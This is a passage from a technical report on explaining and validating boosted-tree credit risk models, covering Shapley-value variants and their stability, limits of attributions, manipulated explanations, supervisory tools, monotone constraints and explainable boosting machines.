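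The interventional version keeps the known fact fixed and draws the unknown one from the whole population, ignoring any link between them. With card use known to be high, half of the draws have a late payment (prediction 0) and half do not (−3), so the expected prediction is −1.5. With only the late payment known, it is −1.25, the average of 0 and −2.5. Averaging over the two orders in which the facts can be learned gives 0.875 to card use and 1.125 to the late payment. But both expected predictions include applicants who never occur, since the −3 is for high card use without a late payment and the −2.5 is for low card use with one.

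The conditional version draws the unknown fact only from people who share the known one. Everyone with high card use has also paid late, so learning either fact moves the prediction to 0. Whichever fact is learned first receives the whole change, and averaging over the two orders gives each fact a value of 1.

Two changes to the model, neither of which alters the PD of any real applicant, show what each version measures. The first replaces the −3 with −1. The second makes the model ignore late payments, so that it gives −4 to anyone with low card use and 0 to anyone with high card use.

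| Model | Interventional: card use, late payment | Conditional: card use, late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.875, 1.125 | 1, 1 |
| −3 replaced by −1 | 1.375, 0.625 | 1, 1 |
| Late payments ignored | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The interventional version reverses its ranking because of a prediction the bank will never use. The conditional version gives half the credit to a variable the last model does not contain, because a late payment implies high card use.

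Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example much like the last row to argue for the interventional version. They treat the inputs as causes of the program's output, so the natural test is to set some inputs directly and leave the others unchanged. The original SHAP theory used the conditional definition, and its software used the interventional one only as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional definition is the right one.

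Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. In one test, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's variables by their Shapley values, and reset up to ten of them to the average in that order. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This favours the interventional version for explaining a model, but the test partly guarantees the result, because that version measures something very close to the effect of resetting one input while holding the others fixed. In a second test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of those 40, because it shared credit among genes that carried the same information.

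A validator who wants to know what a boosted tree does should normally use interventional Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also recommends them as the default for tabular data, with conditional values as a supplement when variables are closely related. Conditional values could also help a validator check whether a credit model's inputs are proxies for a characteristic that the bank deliberately left out. When Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, conditional values still attributed part of its predictions to that variable because it was correlated with the inputs.

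### The version the software actually runs

The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which weights each branch by how many training borrowers went down it, generally matches neither definition. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes this to an implicit assumption that the variables in the splits are independent of the others.

The path-dependent version can also give different answers for trees that make identical predictions. Suppose a few applicants have only one of the two risk factors, too few to affect the averages. Card use gets about 1.6 and the late payment about 0.4 if the tree splits on card use first, but about 0.25 and 1.75 if it splits on late payments first. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues at the card issuer Discover constructed two trees that compute the same function and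 that training software would be about equally likely to produce. The top-ranked variable differed between the two for at least 27% of data points.

Nevertheless, Wettenstein and colleagues describe the path-dependent version as the most widely used in practice, because it is fast and needs no extra data. Users may choose it without knowing, because the SHAP library's default setting, "auto", uses the interventional version if the user supplies a background dataset and the path-dependent version if not. Leaving out this optional dataset can therefore change the reasons a bank gives. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that KernelSHAP, another program in the SHAP family, is in effect interventional, so a validator cannot tell from "we used SHAP" what the developer computed.

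### Other choices to fix and record

Every Shapley value depends on the reference population with which the applicant is compared. If the applicant with both risk factors is compared only with people who have neither, card use gets 1.75 and the late payment 2.25. Compared with people who have all paid late but use their cards lightly, card use gets 2.5 and the late payment gets zero. Both sets of figures are correct, and the appropriate comparison depends on the purpose. A validator studying the whole model might use recent applicants, while a lender explaining a refusal may need to compare the applicant with people who were approved.

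The interventional version also needs a sample to represent that population. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, used 200 people, and the SHAP documentation has recommended between 100 and 1,000. Filom and colleagues show that the mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the sample size, so halving the typical error takes four times as many people. Larger samples used to be slow to run because the algorithm compared every applicant with every member of the sample. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) presents a method whose computation grows with the sum of the number of applicants and the sample size instead of their product. For a million applicants and a sample of 1,000, that means about a million units of work instead of a billion.

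Shapley values also depend on the scale of the output they explain. With all four combinations equally common, the credits in log-odds were 1.0625 and 1.3125, so the late payment got 24% more than card use. If the method explains the PD itself, the credits are 16.3 and 17.7 percentage points, a difference of only 9%. With more variables, even the ranking can change, because going from a PD of 0.1% to 0.7% is a large change in log-odds but a small one in percentage points. Lundberg and colleagues warn that there is no simple way to convert Shapley values exactly from one scale to the other. If the bank rescales its PDs after training, the record should also state whether the attributions explain the score before or after that step.

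To rank variables for the whole model, analysts usually take the average size of each variable's Shapley values, ignoring the sign. Across the four combinations, card use averages 0.875 and late payments 1.125. This average can be small even when a variable has a large effect on a few borrowers. The old phone promotion raised the log-odds of default by about 1.4 for 300 new customers. In a portfolio of 100,000, that would add less than 0.01 to the average for the opening balance, so the variable could rank near the bottom. A plot with one dot per borrower would show those customers as a small cluster far from the rest. Lundberg and colleagues used such plots to find rare but strong risk factors for death in US health data.

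A single Shapley value per variable also hides interactions. Lundberg and colleagues' SHAP interaction values split the applicant's 2.375 into 0.875 for card use, 1.125 for the late payment and 0.375 for the combination. The extra computation is worthwhile for a boosted tree because its developers don't specify which variables interact.

Sarpong and Commey turn these choices into a ten-item checklist, including the output explained, the reference population, the treatment of absent variables, and the random seeds. They wrote it for researchers, but a validator could ask a developer for the same information.

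### Other ways to explain a model

SHAP is one of several methods, and a validator may get a more direct answer from another.

| Method | What it computes | Validation question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | The average prediction after setting one variable to each value in turn for everyone | Does predicted risk move in the expected direction as this variable rises? |
| Accumulated local effects (ALE) | The running total of small changes in the prediction, measured on borrowers whose values are already close | Does it still do so when the variable moves together with others? |
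| Permutation importance | The loss of accuracy after shuffling one variable among borrowers | Does the model's accuracy depend on this variable? |
| LIME | A simple model fitted to the predictions for slightly altered copies of one applicant | Which variables matter most for applicants very similar to this one? |
| Counterfactual explanation | The smallest change that would reverse a decision | How close is this applicant to a different outcome? |

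Partial dependence has the same weakness as the interventional version, because setting everyone's card use to 90% creates borrowers who do not exist. ALE largely avoids this. But both are averages, so the promotion would barely show in either. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention individual conditional expectation plots, which draw a separate curve for each borrower. The test that exposes the promotion, raising new customers' balances from $1,000 to $1,400, amounts to drawing these curves.

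Unlike SHAP as described here, permutation importance uses actual defaults. If a boosted tree has learned a chance pattern in a variable, that variable's Shapley values can be large even though shuffling it doesn't reduce accuracy on new loans. A variable that ranks high on SHAP and low on permutation importance is therefore worth checking for overfitting. But shuffling can understate the importance of a variable with a near-duplicate, because the model still has the other copy.

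LIME and counterfactuals each explain a single applicant's result. LIME's explanation depends on how the analyst defines "slightly altered". A counterfactual depends on the cut-off, and there may be more than one. With a cut-off of 8%, the applicant with both risk factors would have been approved with low card use (7.6%) or with no late payment (4.7%), but of these the applicant can still change only card use.

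### Causes, changes and correctness

A Shapley value describes how a model uses its inputs and does not show what causes a borrower to default. For example, high card use may raise someone's predicted risk because people who lose their jobs tend to run up their cards. Paying off the card would lower the PD but would not bring back the job. Janzing and colleagues state that when they call inputs causes, they mean causes of the program's output, not of anything in the outside world. Sarpong and Commey report that published studies make claims such as "increasing this feature by one unit would change the prediction by that amount", which the standard methods do not support without strong extra assumptions.

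That last claim is wrong even as a description of the model. Card use has a Shapley value of 1.0625 for the applicant with both risk factors, but switching that applicant to low card use would reduce the log-odds by 2.5, from 0 to −2.5. For someone who has never paid late, the same change would reduce them by 1.0. The Shapley value is an average over situations, most of which are not the applicant's own. A validator who wants to know what happens when an input changes should change it and score the applicant again, which takes less time than computing the attribution.

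Shapley values also don't show whether the prediction is right. Local accuracy, despite its name, only means that the credits add up to the model's output. TreeSHAP would divide the recent graduate's mistaken PD of 20% exactly among the variables, and it would do the same with the worthless PDs from a boosted tree trained on randomly shuffled default records.

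## Whether an explanation can serve as validation evidence

A finding is evidence that a model is sound if it would probably have looked different had the model been faulty. An attribution can be exact without meeting this test.

Suppose one in five models that reach a validator has a serious fault, and the validator judges each model by whether a chart of its most important variables looks sensible. If 90% of the sound models and 80% of the faulty ones have sensible charts, a sensible chart lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to 18%, while an odd chart raises it to 33%. These percentages are invented, but whenever most faulty models have sensible charts, an odd chart changes the chance of a fault more than a sensible one does.

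To be useful evidence, an explanation must be faithful, stable, and able to reveal faults in the model. A faithful explanation describes what the model actually does. A stable one does not change when only something irrelevant changes, such as the random seed of the explanation software. Most of the experiments concern stability, probably because anyone can rerun a program and compare the results. Measuring how well explanations reveal faults requires models with known faults and people to look for them.

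### Sampling noise

Some programs, such as KernelSHAP, estimate Shapley values by random sampling, so two runs on the same model and applicant can differ. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated this noise from the effect of retraining the model. Two of their four datasets were on credit, one with 988 German loan applicants and the other with 45,000 borrowers from a public competition called Give Me Some Credit. In one set of runs, they kept the trained model and changed the seed that picked 100 people for the reference sample. In the other, they kept the explainer's settings and retrained the model with new seeds.

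Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the German data, and sampling caused more on the larger dataset. For one neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, two runs on the same model and borrower disagreed about the most important variable 43% of the time. The variables' credits had hardly changed, but several were nearly equal, so a tiny change was enough to reorder them. A lender that lists the top reasons in a refusal letter depends on this order.

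These figures do not apply to a bank that runs TreeSHAP on a boosted tree. Hwang and colleagues used only sampling-based programs, so that they could treat trees and neural networks alike. TreeSHAP returns the same values every time for the same model, applicant and reference sample. Drawing a new reference sample for each run of the interventional version brings some of the noise back, so the bank should store the sample with the model.

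The same experiments show that a stable explanation can still differ from one based on the full training data. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random sample with 100 representative points, repeated runs agreed much better with one another. But for a decision tree, 89% of these explanations differed noticeably from the full-data explanation in their top three variables, compared with 6% for random samples. They note that condensing the sample changes the quantity being estimated, so the difference is not simply error, but a validator who measured only stability would still have picked the wrong method.

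### The reference population

A borrower's explanation can also change when other borrowers in the portfolio change. García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno (2025) applied SHAP to a real credit risk database and identified this dependence on the whole portfolio as the method's main drawback.

In the earlier scorecard example, the applicant's card use got a credit of +0.6, because the weight was +0.9 and the comparison group's average was +0.3. If the bank later takes on customers who use their cards more heavily and the average rises to +0.6, the same applicant's credit falls to +0.3, even though the model and the PD haven't changed.

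Both credits are correct, but the difference between them becomes a problem when a bank compares this year's importance chart with last year's and concludes that the model has changed. The validator has to run both models against the same reference population to test that conclusion.

García-Céspedes and colleagues also found that the interventional and path-dependent versions of SHAP gave very similar results on their data, even with correlated variables. This is reassuring, but the path-dependent version can still give different results for two equivalent trees, as the Discover researchers found.

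### Retraining

For *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Luyun Lin and Yiqing Wang trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally good, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. Lin and Wang then ranked each model's 79 input variables by the total size of their SHAP values.

| Variable | Ranks across the 100 models |
|---|---|
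| Credit limit | 1st in 96 models, 2nd in 4 |
| Two months behind on payments in September | 1st to 3rd |
| September bill | 3rd to 5th |
| Amount paid in September | 3rd to 7th |
| Amount paid in August | 4th to 9th |
| Used revolving credit in August | 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st |
| Eight months behind on payments in April | 79th in every model |

The ranking held at the top and bottom but not in the middle. The result at the bottom is trivial, because each of the five lowest-ranked variables applies to at most 58 of the 30,000 accounts, so none of them could matter much in any model. Only two accounts, for example, were eight months behind in April.

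Lin and Wang summarise the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every model ranks the variables identically and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. With $m$ rankings of $n$ variables,

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $S$ adds up the squared gaps between each variable's total rank and the average total. Their result was 0.9775, which sounds almost perfect. But W would also be about 0.978 if 22 variables in the middle of the list came out in a completely random order each time and the other 57 never moved. A high W over many variables therefore says little about any particular one. A validator should ask for the range of ranks of each variable that the bank intends to rely on.

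Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, trace part of this instability to boosting itself. When the first tree uses one of two near-duplicate variables, it removes part of the signal they share, so both become less useful to later trees. They say the variable chosen first keeps a slight advantage and gains a growing share of the importance over thousands of trees. When they added trees to a single model, the importance within a group of five similar variables became steadily more concentrated.

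They tested the idea on artificial data with 5,000 records and 50 variables in ten groups of five. They repeated each experiment 50 times with newly drawn data and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the importance rankings, where 1 means identical order.

| What they explained | Variables in a group unrelated | Correlation of 0.9 within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 |
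| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 |
| Average over 30 models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Average over a deliberately varied set of models | 0.973 | 0.977 |

Averaging over independently trained models removes nearly all the effect of correlation, and changing the seed works as well here as the researchers' more elaborate method. The very large model is weaker evidence for their explanation. It was the least stable even when the variables were unrelated, and it predicted worse than the others, so something besides the head start must be wrong with it.

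Part of the variation in the table comes from the newly drawn data. A bank normally has one dataset, so the closer comparison is Caraker and colleagues' test that kept the data fixed and varied only the training. Stability in that test was 0.978 for a single model and 0.995 for the average. It can be much lower on real data. On a medical dataset with 30 tumour measurements, 21 pairs of which had correlations above 0.9, the single best model scored 0.376 and the average across varied models scored 0.925. Credit files that hold six consecutive monthly bills could have a similar problem.

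### Averages and the model in use

A bank has to decide what it wants to explain before it averages explanations across models. In the earlier example, two models had nearly the same AUC, but one relied mainly on card use and the other on the balance relative to income. An average of their explanations gives the two variables similar credit and describes neither model. If the bank uses the first model, the validator needs to know that it relies mainly on card use, which the average does not show.

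An explanation that changes after retraining may still be faithful, because the model itself has changed. Stability under retraining is evidence about the data and the training procedure, since it shows which variables any good model would use, while faithfulness is whether the explanation accurately describes the one model that will approve applicants. A validator needs evidence of both, and a single calculation can provide it only if the bank also makes its decisions with the average of the retrained models.

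### Tests of faithfulness

Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, measured stability and faithfulness on 590,540 online card transactions. For stability, they drew 30 random sets of 200 test transactions, ranked the variables by SHAP in each set, and compared the rankings.

| Model | Kendall's W |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.991 |
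| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.496 |
| Transformer (another neural network for sequences) | 0.509 |
| Graph neural network, which links transactions that share a card or merchant | 1.000 |

The graph network's perfect score is not comparable with the other scores because it refers to 64 numbers the network computes internally, not to the original variables. Uddin and Aziz consider the XGBoost result good enough for documentation under the 2011 guidance, which they treat as still in force. They did not retrain the models for this test, so the 0.991 only means that 200 transactions are enough to recover the ranking of one fixed model. Lin and Wang's experiment does not contradict that.

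To test faithfulness, they kept only the variables that SHAP ranked highest, blanked out the rest, and measured the model's AUC. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.50 with the top five variables, the same as guessing, and 0.51 with the top 15. Removing only the top five lowered the AUC by 0.19. The top five variables therefore mattered to the model, but even the top 15 were not enough for it to perform much better than guessing.

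This kind of test can be misleading, since blanking out more than 400 of 431 variables produces transactions unlike any in the training data, and the model may fail for that reason alone. The LSTM's results are also hard to trust because one reported AUC is slightly negative, which is impossible.

Synthetic data allow a cleaner test because the researcher knows which variables matter. Alonso-Robisco and Carbó (2022) took this approach at the Bank of Spain in *Accuracy of explanations of machine learning models for credit decisions*, which *Computational Economics* published in November 2025. They generated datasets that resemble typical credit data, trained models that cannot be interpreted directly, and compared the explanations with the relationships built into the data. In a short summary, *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models?*, they report that SHAP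 identified the relevant variables better than permutation importance, but that the explanations could vary considerably with the dataset and the type of model.

Tests like this compare the explanation with the truth about the borrowers, whereas faithfulness is about whether the explanation matches the model. If a boosted tree has learned something false, a faithful explanation will reproduce the error and score worse on the test. The result is still useful to a bank because it indicates how often the whole process, from data to chart, identifies the right variables.

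In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford University compared commercial tools from seven companies with open-source methods on lending models. In one check, they changed the variables that a tool had named as reasons for a refusal, to see whether this lowered the predicted risk more than changing randomly chosen variables. Some tools reliably identified the variables behind a refusal, even for complex models. Others did much worse, and no tool was best at everything. A bank therefore can't justify a product by citing general research on explanation tools, and has to test the product on its own model.

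### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that some inferences from attributions can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods, including SHAP, that are complete (also called locally accurate) and linear, meaning that the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions.

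A model with one variable is enough to show why. Suppose the bank's borrowers fall into five equally large groups by the share of card limits they use, and two models give them these log-odds:

| Share of limits in use | under 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −4.0 | −3.5 | −3.0 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Model B | −2.0 | −3.5 | −3.0 | −2.5 | −4.0 |

In both models, the average log-odds are −3.0 and an applicant who uses 70% of their card limits has log-odds of −2.5, which gives a Shapley value of +0.5. If the applicant's card use rises to 85%, the PD rises from 7.6% to 11.9% in model A but falls to 1.8% in model B. Someone who sees only the Shapley value can't tell which will happen.

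The general proof uses the same method. If a type of model is flexible enough, someone can change its predictions far from an applicant without changing those nearby, and so pair almost any attribution with almost any local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that neural networks easily meet this condition. A large unconstrained boosted tree has much the same freedom, since training can assign any value to any band. Any rule that predicts a model's behaviour around an applicant from that applicant's attribution does no better than chance on some models.

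The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not imply that attributions mislead people about most credit models or are useless in the aggregate. A validator who computes Shapley values for borrowers in all five groups can easily tell the two models apart, because the value for the heaviest card users is +1.0 in model A and −1.0 in model B. A developer can also exclude model B from the start with a monotone constraint on card use.

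The theorem rules out the common practice of reading a positive attribution as a sign that increasing the variable would raise the risk. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that people first decide what they want to know and then query the model directly, for example by rescoring the applicant with a different value of that variable.

### Finding faults

None of the experiments on credit data so far measured how often explanations help a validator find a fault they would otherwise miss. The closest evidence comes from other fields and is discouraging.

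Adebayo and colleagues, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), trained image classifiers to rely on planted clues, such as a blurred background. The explanation methods were ineffective at detecting this reliance when the user did not know the clue in advance. Some methods also pointed to a planted clue in models that did not use it. Variables in credit files have names, unlike clues in images, so a validator who sees "staff review flag" near the top of a list has a better chance of noticing the problem.

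In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) planted problems in tabular data, such as replacing the true ages of some high earners with the average age. They gave 11 data scientists SHAP charts or similar displays for a model of people's incomes, then surveyed 197 others. Many participants took the charts at face value, and few could accurately describe what they showed. If data scientists make these mistakes, bank validators under time pressure probably will too.

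The faulty models from earlier sections suggest which problems a chart of average SHAP values is likely to bring out.

| Fault | Chart of average SHAP values | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on a flag set by the reviewers it will replace | The flag probably ranks high | Ask where each important variable comes from |
| An old phone promotion raises PDs for balances near $1,200 | The balance may rank near the bottom | Raise new customers' balances in steps and rescore them |
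| The PD falls after a fourth missed payment | Missed payments rank high, as everyone expects | Change three missed payments to four and rescore |
| Extra weight on defaulters has inflated every PD | The ranking looks normal | Compare predicted with actual defaults |

The chart helps only with the flag, and only if the validator then asks where the flag came from. A plot with one dot per borrower could also reveal the promotion, but probably not the reversal after the fourth missed payment, because a drop of 0.12 in the log-odds is small compared with the ordinary spread between borrowers.

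FinRegLab and Stanford found a related problem in fair lending. Explanation tools could identify variables associated with differences between groups of applicants, but dropping those variables was a poor way to reduce the differences because other variables carried much of the same information. Software that searched for alternative models worked better. An explanation can therefore help locate a problem, but the obvious fix may fail.

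### Choosing a flattering explanation

Developers want validators to approve their models, and they choose many of the settings behind an explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the provider and recipient have opposing interests. Many explanations of the same decision are defensible, so the provider can pick the most convenient one without lying.

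Suppose a model adds 0.6 to the log-odds of applicants from one district, who make up 20% of all applicants. If the district does not interact with other variables, an explanation that compares these applicants with all applicants attributes +0.48 to the district for each of them. A developer who wants to avoid discussing the district can instead compare each applicant with others from the same district. The attribution is then zero for every applicant, although the model has not changed. The developer can defend this choice as comparing like with like.

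In *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2023), Laberge and colleagues reduced the apparent importance of a sensitive variable by up to 90% without changing the model. They tampered only with the selection of the reference sample, in a way that an auditor's checks on the sample did not detect. Other researchers had already built models that behave fairly on the artificial records that explanation programs create but unfairly on real people.

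Bordt and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to outsiders, such as a refused borrower who receives a few reasons and can't examine the model. A validator in the same bank has the model file, the data and the code, and can choose a reference population before seeing any results, recompute the attributions and compare them with the developer's. The district would immediately reappear in the attributions. The validator can also test the model without explanations, by changing an applicant's district in the data to see how the PD changes.

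Even with access, the validator works for the same bank as the developer and may start from the developer's charts because they are already there. The 2026 guidance also gives banks more freedom in how they organise validators' independence. If the bank bought the model and the vendor provides only scores and explanations, the validator is in almost the same position as the refused borrower, but can usually submit as many test applicants as needed. A bank should negotiate the right to do this before it signs the contract.

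### Supervisors as the audience

In 2020 the ACPR, the French banking and insurance supervisor, published a discussion paper that distinguished four levels of explanation. The first and simplest describes what an algorithm is for and how it performs. The second gives the reasons for a particular result, the third describes approximately how the algorithm works, and the fourth allows an auditor to reproduce its behaviour exactly. An attribution falls in the middle of this scale. Exact reproduction is easy for a boosted tree, since anyone with the model file can recompute every PD, but it does not tell an auditor whether the model makes sense.

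In 2021 the ACPR held a "tech sprint", a short competition in which teams had to explain credit risk models they could query but not look inside. An examiner faces much the same situation with a bank's model. The exercise showed the supervisor what current methods can produce under those conditions. But the competition had no control group, so it can't show whether examiners who receive such explanations catch more faulty models than examiners who don't.

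According to *Project Noor* (2025), the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is building a prototype to help supervisors verify a model's transparency, assess its fairness and test its robustness. The project's partners are the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, and HKMA's *Calendar of Events 2025* also lists the Saudi Central Bank. BIS stresses that banks remain responsible for explaining their models and that Noor will not set definitive standards.

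The latest news is from 4 September 2026, when Eddie Yue, the HKMA's chief executive, told bankers that the partners expected to test the prototype in the following quarter and hoped to launch it early in 2027 (香港中通社, *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出*, 2026). The partners do not appear to have published any test results by early December. Yue also said that banks would have access to the toolkit, which would give both sides a common method but would also let developers adjust a model or its settings until the toolkit's output looked good. If the published results show how many planted faults users found in test models, they will fill the largest gap in this research.

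### Uses that the evidence supports

Explanations are a reasonable way to decide what to test. A validator can use a ranking of variables to decide which variables' origins to check first, and the top few places are fairly dependable, at least in Lin and Wang's data. A plot with one dot per borrower can help the validator find small groups with unusual credits. Comparing the rankings of several retrained models shows which variables can stand in for one another. The validator can then look for borrowers who are high on one such variable and low on the other, since the choice of model affects them most.

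The evidence does not support approving a model because its chart looks intuitive, relying on the order of variables in the middle of a ranking, or using one applicant's attribution to predict what would happen if a variable changed.

The statement "the most important variables are consistent with business intuition" would be true of most faulty models. It is far more useful to report that 300 new customers had unusually high credits for their opening balance, and that the PD spiked around $1,200 when the validator varied the balance. If direct checks of this kind catch half of all serious faults and never fail a sound model, a model that passes them has an 11% chance of being faulty, compared with 18% for a model whose chart looks sensible.

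## Boosted trees constrained so that they can be read directly

A developer can restrict the training of a boosted-tree model so that people can read the model itself, rather than rely on post-hoc explanations. This is interpretability by construction. A model has this property if the bank could delete the trees and still compute every applicant's PD exactly from the remaining charts and tables. A scorecard qualifies because its table of weights is the model. SHAP attributions don't meet this test because, although they add up correctly for applicants the model has already scored, they can't be used to score a new one.

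Monotone constraints alone also fail the test, but they provide a guarantee that no chart can. Shallow trees and explainable boosting machines pass it, at least in theory.

### Monotone constraints, split by split

A monotone constraint ensures that raising a chosen variable never lowers an applicant's predicted risk if the other variables stay the same. The developer can also require that raising a variable, such as income, never increases the predicted risk. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* explains that the developer enters 1, −1 or 0 (no constraint) for each variable. The software enforces these constraints as it grows each tree.

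The software first checks each candidate split. The false drop in risk after a fourth missed payment came from a split that gave customers with four missed payments a leaf number of −0.41, against roughly zero for those with fewer. If risk must rise with missed payments, the software rejects this split, however large its gain, and looks for another. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) describes this rule for boosted trees in general.

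Checking each split on its own is not enough, because a later split on another variable can undo the order. Suppose a tree first separates customers with fewer than two missed payments (leaf number −0.2) from the rest (+0.6), correctly giving the higher number to those with more missed payments. It then splits the safer group by recent credit applications, which have no constraint. Most of that group gets −0.3, but the tenth with two or more applications gets +0.7. The tree would then score a customer with two or more applications as safer after a second missed payment, because the leaf number would fall from +0.7 to +0.6.

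XGBoost prevents this by passing bounds down the tree. According to *split_evaluator.h* in its source code, both sides of a split inherit the bounds of the group they came from. If the split uses a constrained variable, the midpoint of the two new numbers, here 0.2, becomes a ceiling for one side and a floor for the other.

| Customer with several recent applications | One missed payment | Two missed payments |
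|---|---|---|
| Without bounds | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| With bounds | +0.2 | +0.6 |

Every tree respects the monotonic constraint, so their sum does too. This guarantee covers every possible applicant, whereas rescoring a million customers tests only those customers. The guarantee does not cover missing values, because the constraint applies only to comparisons between two numbers.

The midpoint is stricter than necessary, since a ceiling of 0.6 would also have kept the order. In *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) criticised LightGBM for using the same rule. They proposed looser bounds and a penalty on constrained splits near the top of a tree, where such splits restrict the most leaves. On US census data, their best method reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training but by only about 0.1% at the model's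 best point. Later trees can recover much of the accuracy lost to an overly strict bound. According to XGBoost's documentation, constraints can also rule out every available split and leave trees needlessly shallow, in which case allowing more candidate cut-offs can help.

Constraining the phone-promotion model so that predicted risk could not fall as the opening balance rose would partly fix it, because the PD of new customers could no longer jump to 20% at $1,150 and drop back to 6% at $1,250. But a constraint would not fix the problem with the flag set by the bank's reviewers, because flagged customers did default more often.

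### When "all else equal" misleads

The guarantee applies only when the other variables stay fixed, but real customers rarely change one variable at a time. Suppose a customer with a PD of 6.3% opens a second card, which cuts her share of card limits in use from 85% to 50%. The lower card use subtracts 0.5 from her log-odds, but the new application adds 0.3 and the shorter average age of her accounts adds 0.4. Her PD rises to 7.6%, although the model obeys its constraint on card use. A bank would therefore mislead her by saying that "lower card use always reduces your risk score".

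The same gap appears between customers. A model in which a larger loan always means more risk for a given customer can still give customers with larger loans lower PDs on average, because lenders grant large loans mainly to people with high incomes. A validator who plots average PD against loan size may see a falling line and wrongly report a broken constraint.

### Shallow trees and the functional ANOVA form

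A tree of depth 1 makes one split on one variable. If every tree in the model has depth 1, the developer can collect the trees that use a given variable, such as card utilisation, and add them together. Suppose there are two. One adds 0.40 above 80% of limits and subtracts 0.11 otherwise, and the other adds 0.10 above 30% and subtracts 0.15 otherwise. Together they give −0.26 below 30%, −0.01 between 30% and 80%, and +0.50 above 80%. This is a scorecard characteristic with three bands, except that the software chose the cut-offs.

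A tree of depth 2 can combine two variables. Yang and colleagues sort the leaves by the variables on the path to them. A leaf that depends only on card use goes into the card-use curve, and a leaf that depends on card use and recent applications goes into a table for that pair. Adding up the leaves gives the functional ANOVA form (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance):

$$s(x) = c + \sum_{a} m_a(x_a) + \sum_{a<b} q_{ab}(x_a, x_b)$$

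Here $s(x)$ is the log-odds, $c$ is a constant, each $m_a$ is a curve for one variable, and each $q_{ab}$ is a chart for a pair of variables. The sum reproduces the trees' output exactly. Deeper trees would add terms for three or more variables.

There are many ways to write the same model in this form, because anyone can move part of a curve into a pair chart without changing a single PD. To get a unique version, the developer requires every term to average zero over each of its variables:

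$$\int m_a(x_a)\,dx_a = 0, \qquad \int q_{ab}(x_a,x_b)\,dx_a = \int q_{ab}(x_a,x_b)\,dx_b = 0$$

A procedure called purification moves single-variable effects out of a pair chart and into the curves for the two variables. It subtracts each row's average from the chart and adds it to one variable's curve, does the same with the columns and the other curve, and repeats until nothing changes. Finally, it centres the curves and adds their averages to the constant.

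The small model from the section on Shapley values shows the result. Its log-odds were −4.0 with neither risk factor, −3.0 with high card use only, −2.5 with a past late payment only, and 0 with both. If the four groups are equally common, purification gives a constant of −2.375, a card-use curve of ±0.875, a late-payment curve of ±1.125 and this pair chart:

| | No late payment | Past late payment |
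|---|---|---|
| Low card use | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| High card use | −0.375 | +0.375 |

For an applicant with both risk factors, the terms add up to −2.375 + 0.875 + 1.125 + 0.375 = 0. The Shapley value of card use is its curve plus half the pair chart, or 1.0625, as before. A reader can therefore work out the attributions from the curves and charts, but not the reverse.

The curves also depend on how the averages weight borrowers. With equal groups, the card-use curve rises by 1.75 from low to high. If 70% of borrowers have neither risk factor and 10% fall in each of the other groups, it rises by about 1.55, although every PD stays the same. A validator who compares this year's curves with last year's should check that both used the same weights.

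### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) produces the same kind of model in a different way. Schwartz and colleagues describe the steps. The software fits a small tree to the current errors using only the first variable, adds a tiny fraction of it to the model, and recomputes the errors. It does the same with each of the other variables in turn, then starts again with the first, making up to ten thousand passes in all. Each variable's curve is the sum of its trees. If the developer wants interactions, the software then fits trees on selected pairs of variables in a similar way.

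The fraction is so small that the order of the variables hardly matters. Taking turns should also limit the advantage that ordinary boosting gives to whichever of two near-duplicate variables it picks first, since both are fitted while most of the signal is still unexplained.

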